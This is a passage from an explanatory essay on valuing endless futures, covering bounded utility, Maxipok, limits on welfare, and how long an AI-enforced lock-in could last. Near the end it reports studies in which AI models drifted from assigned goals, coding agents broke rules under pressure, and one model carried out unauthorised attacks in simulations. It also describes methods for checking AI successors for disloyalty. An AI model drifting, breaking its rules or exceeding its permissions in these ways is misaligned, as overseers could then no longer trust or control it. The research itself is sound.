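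Rank-discounting can also make people change their plans. Suppose β is 0.98 and both futures begin with the same twenty periods at 6.5. Reflect then scores 5.95 and Early scores 6, so people plan to choose Early. After those periods, if they rank only the remaining ones, Reflect scores 6.09 and they choose it instead. Zuber and Asheim acknowledge that their rule can be inconsistent over time, though they find that this causes no trouble in the two growth models they study.

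## An upper limit on total value

Maximin and rank-discounting give priority to the people who are worst off, which stops large later gains from outweighing early losses. A ceiling on the value of a whole history also limits what later gains can outweigh, whoever receives them. Because the history's value can't exceed the ceiling, however long it lasts or well it goes, further welfare eventually adds almost nothing.

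### The formula and the case for it

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes one such view, bounded total utilitarianism. We add up the welfare of everybody who ever lives, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, and apply a function *f* that always increases but never exceeds some bound:

*V* = *f*(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ)

For example, let *f*(*x*) be *x*/(*x* + 5,000) for totals of zero or more, which puts the ceiling at 1. Short has a total of 5,000 and is worth 0.5. A future with ten times that total is worth 0.91, and one with a thousand times that total is worth 0.999. The 5,000 in the formula is arbitrary, and a larger number would make value approach the ceiling more slowly.

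Because *f* always increases, the ceiling never changes the ranking of two futures with known, finite totals. For example, Early passes Short in period 834 with or without the ceiling. The ceiling makes a difference when we compare gambles.

The main argument for a ceiling is a thought experiment about a future that Forethought calls common-sense utopia. In this future, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. They have replaced war with bargaining, and Earth is a natural paradise. Suppose we could trade a guarantee of this for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction in the near future. Intuitively, nothing could be good enough to justify the gamble.

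If extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth a thousandth as much as the better future. Someone who would refuse it however good that future was must think that no future is more than a thousand times as valuable as common-sense utopia. So the intuition supports a ceiling, but the ceiling could be a thousand times the value of common-sense utopia.

If the upper limit on value is low, people must refuse gambles with much better odds. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses gambles to define how much better one future is than another. One future is more than twice as good as a second if a 50–50 gamble between the first and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. Someone who would choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 60% chance of the best future humanity could achieve, with extinction otherwise, must therefore think that common-sense utopia is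 at least 60% as good as that best future. People might also refuse these gambles because they dislike risk, which a later section discusses along with fanaticism.

### Why endless futures tie

The formula covers only finite totals. The obvious way to extend it is to give every infinite total the value that *f* approaches, which is 1 in the example. Early, Reflect, Cycle and Growth then tie at 1 and Short comes last, just as when we ranked them by plain totals. A constant 7 also ties with a constant 6, which violates Strong Pareto.

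Discounting removes the tie, but the ceiling then has no effect on the ranking. Because *f* always increases, applying it to discounted totals leaves their order unchanged.

Weighting futures by their chance of survival doesn't require pure time preference, but it can let unlikely early extinctions decide the ranking. If extinction is certain to come eventually, every possible history has a finite total and we can average their values. But the civilisation described earlier, whose hazard starts at 1% and halves each period, has about a 98% chance of lasting for ever, and if it does, Early and Reflect are both worth 1. The comparison therefore depends on the other 2%, where extinction nearly always comes within a few periods, while Reflect is still behind. This ranks Early higher, and with the example function it would do so however good the institutions after Reflect's ten hard years were.

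It works better to rank futures by *f* first and use limit-discounted utilitarianism to break ties, which restores Strong Pareto. Among endless futures, though, the tie-breaker alone would determine the ranking. It would also count for very little in a gamble. The permanent improvement from 6 to 7 would not justify even a one-in-a-trillion increase in the risk of immediate extinction, because that risk lowers expected value and the improvement only breaks a tie.

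The hyperreals, the number system mentioned earlier that includes infinite numbers, give much the same result. Over ω periods, Early falls short of the ceiling by about 833/ω and Reflect by about 714/ω, so Reflect is better, but by less than any ordinary positive number.

MacAskill leans towards a tie-breaker of this kind in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft about a different way of bounding value. On the Saturation View, an experience adds less value if many similar ones already exist. His simplified version has nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid. For most types, welfare is split equally between the type and its neighbours, and each type can add at most 1 to the value of the world. A world with only one type of experience can't be worth more than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

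This could put Short above Early. Short would be worth about 8.98 if its 5,000 units came equally from the eight types that can have high welfare, while Early would be worth at most 6 if it were a single experience repeated for ever. A welfare stream can't show this difference because it records only the amount of welfare, not the kind. But if all four endless futures are fully varied, they tie at 9 unless we add the tie-breaker.

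*The Reified Referent* argues that MacAskill is wrong to value a pattern apart from anyone's welfare, and quotes Elliott Thornley's complaint that "no one benefits from this variety". MacAskill replied that his claim was about the pattern of value in the world, which can be better without anyone being better off. That is a large departure for people who set out to compare streams of welfare.

### Welfare in distant places

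If total value has an upper limit, the value of what we do depends on how much welfare exists elsewhere. Forethought finds it absurd that we would need to know about ancient societies or alien civilisations to decide what is best today.

The effect can be large. Suppose we must choose between a guarantee of Short and a gamble with a 50% chance of a future with a total welfare of 12,000 and a 50% chance of extinction. If nobody else exists, Short is worth 0.5 and the gamble about 0.35. But if distant aliens already have a total welfare of a million, the gamble adds about 0.000029 to the value of the universe and Short only about 0.000025, so the gamble is better.

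Without a ceiling, we would also prefer the gamble, which has an expected total of 6,000 against 5,000 for Short. The two views agree because any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, and the larger the background population, the shorter the stretch that our choices can affect. Someone who accepts the ceiling and thinks the universe is large should therefore make most choices as if there were no ceiling, and the intuition about common-sense utopia no longer guides those choices. If the background total is infinite and positive, nothing we do makes any difference, which is infinitarian paralysis again.

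Moorhouse and MacAskill consider applying the upper limit to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. Our choices then don't depend on how well aliens fare, but we may choose an option that, for every level of goodness, gives the universe a lower chance of reaching it. On the Saturation View, distant lives affect what we should do only if they resemble ours. This makes our choices depend less on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, but in an infinite universe somebody has probably already had every kind of experience we could create.

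### Why there may be no floor on badness

If goodness has a ceiling, we might expect badness to have a floor. Forethought argues against this with a future in which the whole solar system supports huge numbers of beings in excruciating pain. Somebody could use a technology that might end civilisation painlessly before this happens, but would otherwise make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The essay gives the condition as a chance below 0.1, which must mean the chance of the larger hell.)

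A floor makes the gamble much too attractive. If negative totals mirror positive ones, a total of −5,000 is worth −0.5 and the floor is −1. If the original hell has a total of −5 million, making it ten times larger lowers its value only from about −0.9990 to −0.9999. A one-in-a-thousand chance of escape would then justify a 99.9% risk of the larger hell.

But an upper limit on value without a lower limit has equally strange implications. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. Suppose that common-sense utopia, which needs only one of them, is already close to the upper limit, and that a hell of the same size would be at least as bad as the utopia is good. If somebody used every reachable system to produce suffering, the result would be at least 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who thinks the chance of this is more than one in 10²² must conclude that humanity's survival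 has negative expected value, and that promoting extinction might be one of the best things to do.

If no future can be worth more than 1, but an endless future could be locked in at −1 per period, the total value of that locked-in future falls without limit. Any chance of that lock-in, however small, would then make immediate extinction better than survival.

One reply is that vast numbers of miserable lives are unlikely, because people whose lives are not worth living could choose to end them. But they might not have the choice, and somebody might deliberately create suffering as a threat. Putting the chance of vast numbers of miserable lives below one in 10²² would require extraordinary confidence.

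Another reply is to accept a very low floor. This leads to what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem. Once there is enough suffering in the world, adding an enormous amount more, together with one barely good life, can count as an improvement. He thinks a very low floor would make such cases rare, and that anyone who maximises expected value must accept either fanaticism or cheap suffering. Forethought presents negative value as the strongest argument against the Saturation View. The argument applies equally to bounded total utilitarianism, which has no better way to handle a hell that lasts for ever.

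How we combine good and bad also matters. The formula above subtracts the bad from the good before applying *f*. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a future with a million galaxies of suffering and a million galaxies of flourishing, which cancel out, would become mostly great if we added a single common-sense utopia. We could instead bound the good and the bad separately and then subtract. But if good and bad have equal limits and common-sense utopia is at least halfway to the ceiling, then a civilisation that fills the reachable universe could lose half of its potential value because of one star system's worth of suffering.

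### Maxipok and the two-cluster claim

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) offers utilitarians a rule he calls Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential, for example by a totalitarian regime that nobody ever escapes.

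Maxipok is appealing largely because the future could be so big. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, quotes Bostrom's argument that if there is even a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² lives, a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth far more than a billion lives today. Such arguments are strong if value adds up without limit. But size alone doesn't favour Maxipok over improving the futures in which we survive, since a small improvement to 10⁵² lives would also add enormous value.

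Forethought argues that justifying Maxipok also requires the claim that futures fall into two clusters. Under this claim, the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we do can move it outside both clusters. If so, the only way to make a large difference is to make the good cluster more likely.

A ceiling is one reason to expect two clusters, because a wide range of surviving civilisations might come close to it. For finite futures, the ceiling must be low enough that civilisations which survive don't still fall far below it. It must also be high enough that the world isn't already close to it, because otherwise there is little to gain from protecting the future. For endless futures the height doesn't matter, since every future with an infinite positive total reaches the ceiling. The two-cluster claim then holds for futures like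 Early and Reflect, but only because the view gives them the same value.

Another defence of the claim is Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. On this view, a civilisation that could achieve 1% of what is possible would end up achieving perhaps 90%. But an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid learning it so as not to change.

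Another defence is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other, so a civilisation that doesn't find it achieves next to nothing. Forethought is agnostic about this. Even if the best use is rare, people may still find it if they are trying to. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of powered flight, where few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common.

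Even if one use of resources is far better than the rest, space may be divided among different groups, and only some of them may choose that use. The value of the future could then lie anywhere between the two clusters, depending on how much those groups control. If there were very many groups, their differences might average out and leave most futures about equally good, which would support the two-cluster claim. But a deal that gave better-motivated groups a slightly larger share everywhere would still improve the average.

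### The world-government case

Forethought gives an example in which Maxipok does harm. In it, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that risk to zero, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

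If we set the value of survival without the government at 1, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it has a value of 0.95. Accepting it gains 0.01 by raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, but loses 0.05 by reducing the value of survival from 1 to 0.95, for a net loss of 0.04. Maxipok recommends accepting it anyway, because under that rule only the gain in the chance of survival counts.

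Suppose, in the same case, that civilisation without the government would have a welfare of 6 per period for ever. Refusing the government gives a 99% chance of this future, or an expected 5.94 in each later period. Accepting it gives 5.7, so refusing has the higher long-run average. But with a ceiling on total value, 5.7 for ever is worth 1, and a 99% chance of 6 for ever is worth only about 0.99. Accepting the government is then better, and would still be better if it reduced welfare to 0.06 per period. Someone who applies the ceiling would therefore give up 99% of all future welfare to remove a 1% risk.

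The case against the government depends on the danger being limited to this century. If the hazard stayed at 1% in every later century, halving it would double civilisation's expected total, as it did for Early, and that gain would far outweigh a 5% loss. The government would be worth having if it cut the hazard below 0.95%. So without a ceiling on total value or any special priority for survival, a lasting gain in safety can justify a permanent loss of quality.

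### A weaker form of the claim

Some critics think Forethought argues against too strong a version of Maxipok. Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so one counterexample does not refute it. To replace it, we would need a rule that works better in practice. Maxipok also has a political advantage, because rival governments may be able to agree not to end the world even if they can't agree on which values should last.

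These critics defend a weaker two-cluster claim, that most lock-ins away from the best outcomes leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. They allow exceptions, such as an even division of space between a civilisation that uses its share well and one that doesn't. If most bad lock-ins lose this much value, they are themselves existential catastrophes, and people who follow Maxipok will already be trying to prevent them.

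*Beyond Maxipok* also keeps the rule but treats avoiding catastrophe as necessary but not sufficient. If the future turns out to be great, it will almost certainly be because a good process of reflection helped people get there, so setting up such a process is a reasonable aim today. We don't yet know what that process would require, which is a reason not to commit to any particular version.

The weaker claim is more plausible than the strong one, and it doesn't depend on an upper limit on total value. But it doesn't help with the choice between Early and Reflect, because Early's long-run average is 6/7 of Reflect's, about 86%, so locking in Early would be one of the exceptions. People choosing between good institutions now and somewhat better ones later would still have to decide how much the difference is worth.

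## Whether welfare per period is bounded

Many theorems about endless futures assume a limit on the welfare of each period, not on the value of a whole history. Growth violates this assumption. Whether the theorems apply to a real lock-in depends on whether there is a limit to how much welfare a single year or century could contain.

### Four assumptions

People who call welfare "bounded" may mean any of four things:

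- Finite periods: the welfare of each period is a finite number.
- A ceiling: one finite number is at least as high as the welfare of every period.
- A floor: one finite number is at least as low as the welfare of every period.
- A finite total: the running total approaches a finite number.

In Growth, welfare is finite in every period and has a floor, but it has no ceiling and no finite total. In Early, Reflect and Cycle, welfare per period has both a floor and a ceiling, but the total isn't finite. Short has a floor, a ceiling and a finite total. Any stream with a finite total also has a floor and a ceiling, because its welfare per period must approach zero.

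It also matters whether each stream has its own ceiling or all streams share one. Jonsson and Voorneveld let each stream have its own, so they can compare 1 for ever, 2 for ever, 3 for ever and so on without limit. Koopmans assumed that there is a best stream, which rules out such an endless list.

| Rule | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Plain totals | A finite total |
| Discounted totals | A finite discounted total, which a ceiling and a floor guarantee |
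| Running totals | Finite periods |
| Limit-discounted utilitarianism | Discounted differences that add up for every small discount, which a ceiling and a floor guarantee |
| Long-run averages | An average that settles, which a ceiling and a floor do not guarantee |
| Maximin | A floor |
| Chichilnisky's criterion | A ceiling and a floor |

Welfare can have a long-run average even if welfare per period has no upper bound. Suppose welfare is 1 in period 1, 2 in period 4, 3 in period 9 and so on, and zero in all other periods. The good periods get better without limit but also rarer, and the average approaches ½.

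Jonsson and Voorneveld define limit-discounted utilitarianism only for bounded streams, but their formula uses only the differences between two streams, so any growth the streams share cancels out. For example, if we add Growth to both Cycle and Early, both become unbounded, but Cycle's discounted lead still approaches 1.

### What changes when welfare keeps growing

Suppose we postpone Growth by one period and put a 0 in the gap, which gives 0, 1, 2, 3, …. The postponed version is worse by 1 in every period, so the total loss grows without limit. For any stream postponed this way, the total loss after *T* periods equals the original stream's welfare in period *T*. If welfare per period is capped at 12, the total loss can never exceed 12, and under the compensation principle it comes to the stream's long-run average. Because Growth's total loss has no limit, no finite welfare in the gap can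 make up for the delay.

Under the overtaking rule, people should therefore accept any finite loss to start Growth one period earlier. If welfare instead rises to 1,000 and stays there, the loss from each period of delay is 1,000.

Streams that grow this way have a finite discounted total for every discount factor δ below one, so the limit-discounted formula still applies to them. Suppose one stream is 1, 0, 3, 0, 5, 0, … and another is 0, 2, 0, 4, 0, 6, …. The first stream's running lead is 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …, so neither stream stays ahead. The first stream's discounted lead is 1/(1 + δ)², which approaches ¼ as δ approaches one, so the formula ranks it higher. Jonsson and Voorneveld's proof of the link between vanishing discounts and average leads covers such streams too. But a discounted lead of ¼ is a weak reason to choose the first stream when the running lead eventually swings by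 millions.

Growth by a constant percentage causes more trouble. If welfare starts at 1 and grows by 2% each period, its discounted total is 1/(1 − 1.02δ), provided δ is below 1/1.02, or about 0.980. With a discount of 3% per period (δ = 0.97), the total is about 94. With a discount of 1% (δ = 0.99), it is infinite.

Running totals can still compare many of these streams. Suppose one society starts at 1 and grows by 2% per period, while another starts at ½ and grows by 3%. The faster one has higher welfare from period 73 and a higher running total from period 104, and its lead then grows without limit. But if two societies take turns, with one getting 1, 0, 1.02², 0, … and the other getting 0, 1.02, 0, 1.02³, …, the lead swings between them by ever larger amounts. When the discount is small, the discounted lead doesn't settle on a value either, so limit-discounted utilitarianism can't rank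 them.

If welfare could grow by a constant percentage forever, its growth rate would take priority over everything else about a future. A society growing at 2.1% would eventually overtake one growing at 2%, even if it started with a millionth of the welfare. Anyone choosing which constitution to lock in would have to pick the one that gave faster growth, and the level of welfare would only break ties.

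### Why consumption can explode while welfare does not

Economists who study advanced AI take very fast growth seriously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) projects that once machines can do all economically valuable work, output could grow as fast as computing hardware has, at 20–30% a year. The amount of hardware per person can keep growing, unlike the number of brains per person.

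Output is not welfare, though, and each extra unit of consumption may add less welfare than the one before. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper published in revised form in 2024, uses a standard formula in which a number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

If γ is 1, the last term becomes the logarithm of *c*. Jones sets *ū* so that being dead is worth 0 and a year of life in the United States is worth six times what an average person consumes in a year, based on values of about $250,000 for the year of life and $40,000 for consumption. In the table, consumption of 1 is the present American average.

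| Consumption | Welfare if γ = 2 | Welfare if γ = 1 | Welfare if γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 6.99 | 10.6 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.999999 | 19.8 | 2,004 |

If γ is above 1, the last term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption rises, so welfare never exceeds *ū*. With γ = 2 that ceiling is 7, and even infinite consumption would only take a person from Early's level to Reflect's. If γ is 1 or less, welfare has no ceiling. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year for ever. When γ = 1, welfare rises by about 0.02 a year, a steady rise like the one in our example future. When γ = ½, welfare eventually grows by about 1% a year, so the total is no longer finite if the discount is small enough.

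Under the same formula, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero if γ is 1 or more. With γ = 2, a person with a seventh of today's consumption has a welfare of 0, and one with a hundredth has a welfare of −93. Diminishing returns can therefore put a ceiling on welfare without the floor that many theorems also need.

Jones uses the formula to calculate the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking to get the benefits of AI. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year. The table shows the results.

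| γ | Consumption grows 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones discounts by 1% a year for time preference, after allowing for births, and by another 1% for deaths. With γ = 2, discounted total welfare per person is then 325 without AI and 350 with immediate infinite consumption. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of survival times 350 is more than 325, which means the risk must be below 7.1%.

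If we discount less, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero unless AI also makes people live longer. Ordinary growth would bring welfare per period close to 7 anyway, so infinite consumption now only gets us there sooner, for a total gain of about 50. A risk of extinction lowers expected welfare in every later year, and over an endless future those losses add up to more than any gain from getting there sooner.

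If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in return for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. Growiec and Prettner also find that the answer depends on whether utility is bounded. With realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would give up a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop the technology if some risk remained. The planner would drop that refusal only if utility were unbounded, and even then would give up a remarkable amount for safety.

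This is weak evidence for a ceiling on how much consumption can raise a person's welfare. All the columns in the first of these two tables fit the present value of a year of life, so we can't use that figure to choose between them. Economists have other reasons to choose a γ above 1, but they infer it from people on ordinary incomes, and nobody has had a million times as much to spend.

### Growing populations and digital minds

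A limit on each person's welfare does not limit total welfare per period if the number of people can grow. If everyone has a welfare of 6 and the population grows by 2% per period, total welfare also grows by 2% per period.

The lower death rate makes such a difference in Jones's results because longer lives are not subject to the diminishing returns that limit the value of consumption. In his simple example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. The population eventually doubles, so someone who adds up welfare without discounting would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction in exchange.

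Digital minds could make populations grow much faster. As Growiec and Prettner point out, software can be copied perfectly at no cost and run on all available hardware. If the number of digital minds grew with hardware at 25% a year, and each had the same positive welfare, discounted total welfare would be infinite for any annual discount factor of 0.8 or more. Carl Shulman and Bostrom have argued that digital minds could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources, for example by running faster, costing less to support or feeling more intense pleasure.

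We know little about how intense such pleasure could be. Forethought reports a survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does the same. These findings may be compatible, since returns could diminish within each kind of experience while intensity differs enormously between kinds.

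Human experience may also be a poor guide to what other minds could feel. Forethought suggests an evolutionary reason why terrible pain is easier to produce in people than great joy. An animal can be killed in a few minutes and lose all its future offspring, but it can't gain nearly as much in that time. Minds that did not evolve under this pressure might have joys as intense as the worst human pain.

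Whether welfare per period is bounded also depends on what welfare is. Suppose we build a mind that wants a wonderful life far more strongly than any human wants anything. If welfare is getting what one wants, that mind might gain enormously from such a life. Or, because its desire is so strong, it might get less satisfaction than a human would from an ordinary good life. Forethought knows of no settled way to compare the two.

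### Limits on resources and computation

Digital minds are a good reason to doubt that there is a low limit on welfare per period, but they still need hardware and energy. Forethought argues that if experiences depend on computation, a given amount of resources can produce only so much welfare, because it can support only so much computation. More generally, the most widely accepted physical theories seem to allow only finitely many arrangements of matter and energy in the part of the universe we can reach.

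If the number of possible arrangements is finite and each has a finite value, welfare per period has a maximum and a minimum, whatever welfare consists in. This assumes that the welfare of a period depends only on what exists during it. Someone who thinks an achievement is worth more because of the long history behind it could reject the argument, since the number of possible histories keeps growing.

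Explosive growth would reach these limits sooner. An economy that filled one star system and grew by 20% a year would need all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach in under 280 years. At 2% a year, this would take about 2,560 years. Nobody could travel to most of them in that time, so growth would have to slow much earlier unless each system could support vastly more. Growiec and Prettner assume that energy will not limit growth, which may be reasonable for the period they study, but they agree that infinite output in finite time is physically impossible.

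The case for some ceiling is therefore strong, although its height is very uncertain. That uncertainty can make the expected ceiling infinite even if every possible ceiling is finite. Suppose there is a ½ chance that the ceiling is 2, a ¼ chance that it is 4, a ⅛ chance that it is 8 and so on. The expected ceiling is then 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. To keep expected welfare finite in a future that will reach the ceiling, we need a number that we are sure the ceiling can't exceed, or at least probabilities that shrink faster than these as the ceiling rises.

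Delay also still loses a great deal of welfare if the ceiling is high. If welfare eventually levels off at 10²² times today's level, starting one period later loses as much welfare as 10²² periods like ours contain.

### Whether the total itself is finite

The physical limits that support a ceiling on welfare per period may also make total welfare finite. If a civilisation has a finite amount of usable energy and every thought uses some minimum amount, it must eventually stop thinking.

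*Time without end* (Dyson, 1979) proposed a way around this. Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on structure and not on any particular material, so a suitable copy of a creature could live at a lower temperature. At half the temperature, it would have the same experiences at half the speed and use a quarter of the power, so each moment of experience would take half as much energy. A society could make its energy last longer and longer by cooling as the universe did.

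Cooling alone is not enough. The waste heat a society produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls with the cube, so a society that stayed active below a certain temperature would overheat. Dyson's solution was for the society to hibernate for a growing fraction of the time and keep radiating heat while it slept.

In Dyson's example, both the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake fall in proportion to *t*^(−3/8), where *t* is the age of the universe. Experience then accumulates at a rate proportional to *t*^(−3/4), so its total is infinite, while energy is used at a rate proportional to *t*^(−9/8), so its total is finite. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

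The long-run average of welfare in Dyson's future depends on how we divide time into periods. Each century contains less experience than the one before, so if experience is equally good throughout, welfare per century shrinks towards zero and the long-run average is zero, the same as for a future in which everyone dies. But if we choose periods that each contain the same amount of experience, the future is a constant stream like Early. Running totals and limit-discounted utilitarianism rank it above Short either way, because its total welfare is infinite.

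Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that Dyson's scheme can't work. Dyson assumed that the universe would keep cooling, but astronomers have since found evidence that its expansion is accelerating. If a constant energy of empty space drives the acceleration, faint radiation will keep the universe above a fixed temperature. A society could get colder than that only by using energy for refrigeration. Every moment of experience would then require some minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply would allow only finitely many moments.

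They also think Dyson's scheme fails in any universe that expands for ever. They calculate that a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy, even if an infinite amount came within view, because matter and radiation thin out faster than machines can gather them. Hibernation requires an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break, and if nobody is awake to repair it, the society never wakes.

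Computers that use almost no energy do not solve the problem. In principle, a slow enough computation need not produce heat, but erasing data does. A civilisation with finite matter has finite memory, so it must eventually erase something old to learn anything new. Without erasing anything, it could only reshuffle the same data for ever, which Krauss and Starkman do not count as life.

In NASA's *Life in the Universe*, the abstract of a talk, Dyson described a six-month "friendly battle" in which neither side would yield. Krauss explains in Creative Nonfiction's *The Illusion of Immortality in a Physical Universe* that the dispute depended on whether a society could keep losing energy in ever smaller amounts, as an analog system might, or whether quantum mechanics sets a minimum amount. Other physicists accepted Krauss and Starkman's analysis in *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future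 of civilizations* and concluded that an eternal civilisation appears impossible even in principle.

The argument from a minimum temperature seems the most persuasive, but only if the energy of empty space stays constant. Krauss and Starkman admit that exotic effects of gravity might let life or information escape into new universes, though they consider this far more speculative. They also assume that consciousness has a physical basis in computation. So given the physics they describe, a finite total is more likely than an infinite one, but not certain.

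If total welfare were finite, we could again compare futures by adding up their welfare, and limit-discounted utilitarianism would give the same ranking. The average-reward rule would be useless because every future would score zero. The end would still be very remote, since Krauss and Starkman put the physical limit on a civilisation at more than 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years. Reflect would therefore still rank above Early if both ended at the same date.

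But futures with the same fixed supply of energy can end at different dates. Suppose there is enough energy for 5,000 units of welfare, however quickly people use it. Short would use it all in fifty periods, while Early would run out during period 834, and the two would be equally good. Lasting longer would then have no value in itself. The only drawback of ten periods of deliberation would be the energy that people used or lost during them, and better institutions would be worth waiting for if they produced enough extra welfare from the remaining energy.

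## How long an AI-enforced lock-in could last

Early gives 6 in every period forever, which no real institution could do. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes the most detailed case that an institution could last even for millions of years. It makes three claims, all of which assume that AGI exists.

- People will be able to preserve highly nuanced specifications of values far into the future without losing any information.
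- With enough investment, people could build AGI-based institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently and faithfully until something outside stopped them, or until the values themselves called for an end.
- One of these institutions could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions, provided that a large majority of economic and military powers worldwide backed its creation and enabled it to defend itself.

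These claims are about what is feasible, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say little about how likely anyone is to create such a lock-in. They are most confident that one could last millions of years on Earth, because a society could last that long without changing at all. Lasting a trillion years would require leaving Earth and surviving physical events that nobody can yet predict. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

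### Storing values

Past rulers could leave little more than written instructions. The Bible does not record enough of its writers' views for us to work out what they would have thought about later technologies. With AGI, an institution could preserve a whole mind, either a digital emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed a wide range of difficult cases with the founders. Later officials could start up this mind and ask it what to do.

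The stored mind must also stay the same. The simplest method is to keep several copies and correct them by majority vote. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks. The majority of three copies is then wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of eleven about once in two billion checks. Repeating each step of a calculation on several machines protects the calculation in the same way. The extra hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a trillion-step calculation needs about twice as much per step as a million-step one.

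This works only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a computer destroys everything in it, so the institution would also keep copies in distant places and replace any that it lost. Suppose it has ten sites that fail independently, each with a 10% chance of destruction in any century, and it rebuilds the lost ones before the next century begins. The chance of losing all ten in one century is then one in ten billion, and the records should last about a trillion years. But if there is also a one-in-10,000 chance per century of a disaster that destroys every site at once, the expected time falls to about a million years, and adding more sites would hardly increase it.

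### Checking successors against the original

The institution also needs AI systems that share its goals, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because human-level systems would be good enough and their goals would only need to be close to the founders' own. A dominant institution could also ban rival systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods.

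An AI system has to learn about the world to be useful, and learning might change its values even without a hardware error. The institution could limit this by giving the most power to the systems that have changed least. For a difficult decision, it would start several fresh copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each in a different way and let them compare their conclusions. If the answers depended on the order in which the copies heard the arguments, something would be wrong. The institution would often reset systems doing routine work to a tested state. Systems doing research need long experience, so they would instead have supervisors with less exposure to the subject, who would approve each new idea. The supervisors could also test them in simulated crises and inspect their computations for signs of disloyalty.

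Some new argument might still make the fresh copies disagree with one another. A cautious institution could avoid that argument, stop philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress. That would make the lock-in more durable, but the institution would lose any chance to discover better values. If careful reflection would lead everyone to similar conclusions, only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve very different values.

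Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could probably eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to, though they admit they can't identify and rule out every source. This seems the weakest step in their argument, because even a tiny yearly chance of drift matters over a million years.

Tests of recent AI systems have found drift, though over far shorter spans. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI models to maximise the profits of a simulated fund while other messages urged them to cut emissions. The newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps, but many drifted when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models a rule to follow over twelve programming tasks. Under pressure,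 two of them broke the rule much more often when it conflicted with security or privacy, and violations tended to increase during a run. More capable models do not necessarily do better. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, though OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. These results are a reason to check successors against the original instead of trusting the record they inherit, but they are weak evidence of what a civilisation could achieve with centuries of effort.

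### Preventing outside disruption

The argument about outside threats assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. AI systems do every essential job, so people can't bring the institution down by refusing to work, and it has no human soldiers who might join a coup. It would need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or settling space beyond its control.

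Surveillance would probably be affordable. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match or exceed a common estimate for the human brain cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect the price to fall. They think constant surveillance of everybody would take only a small share of economic output, though much less surveillance might be enough. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a single attack could cause worldwide problems if power were sufficiently centralised.

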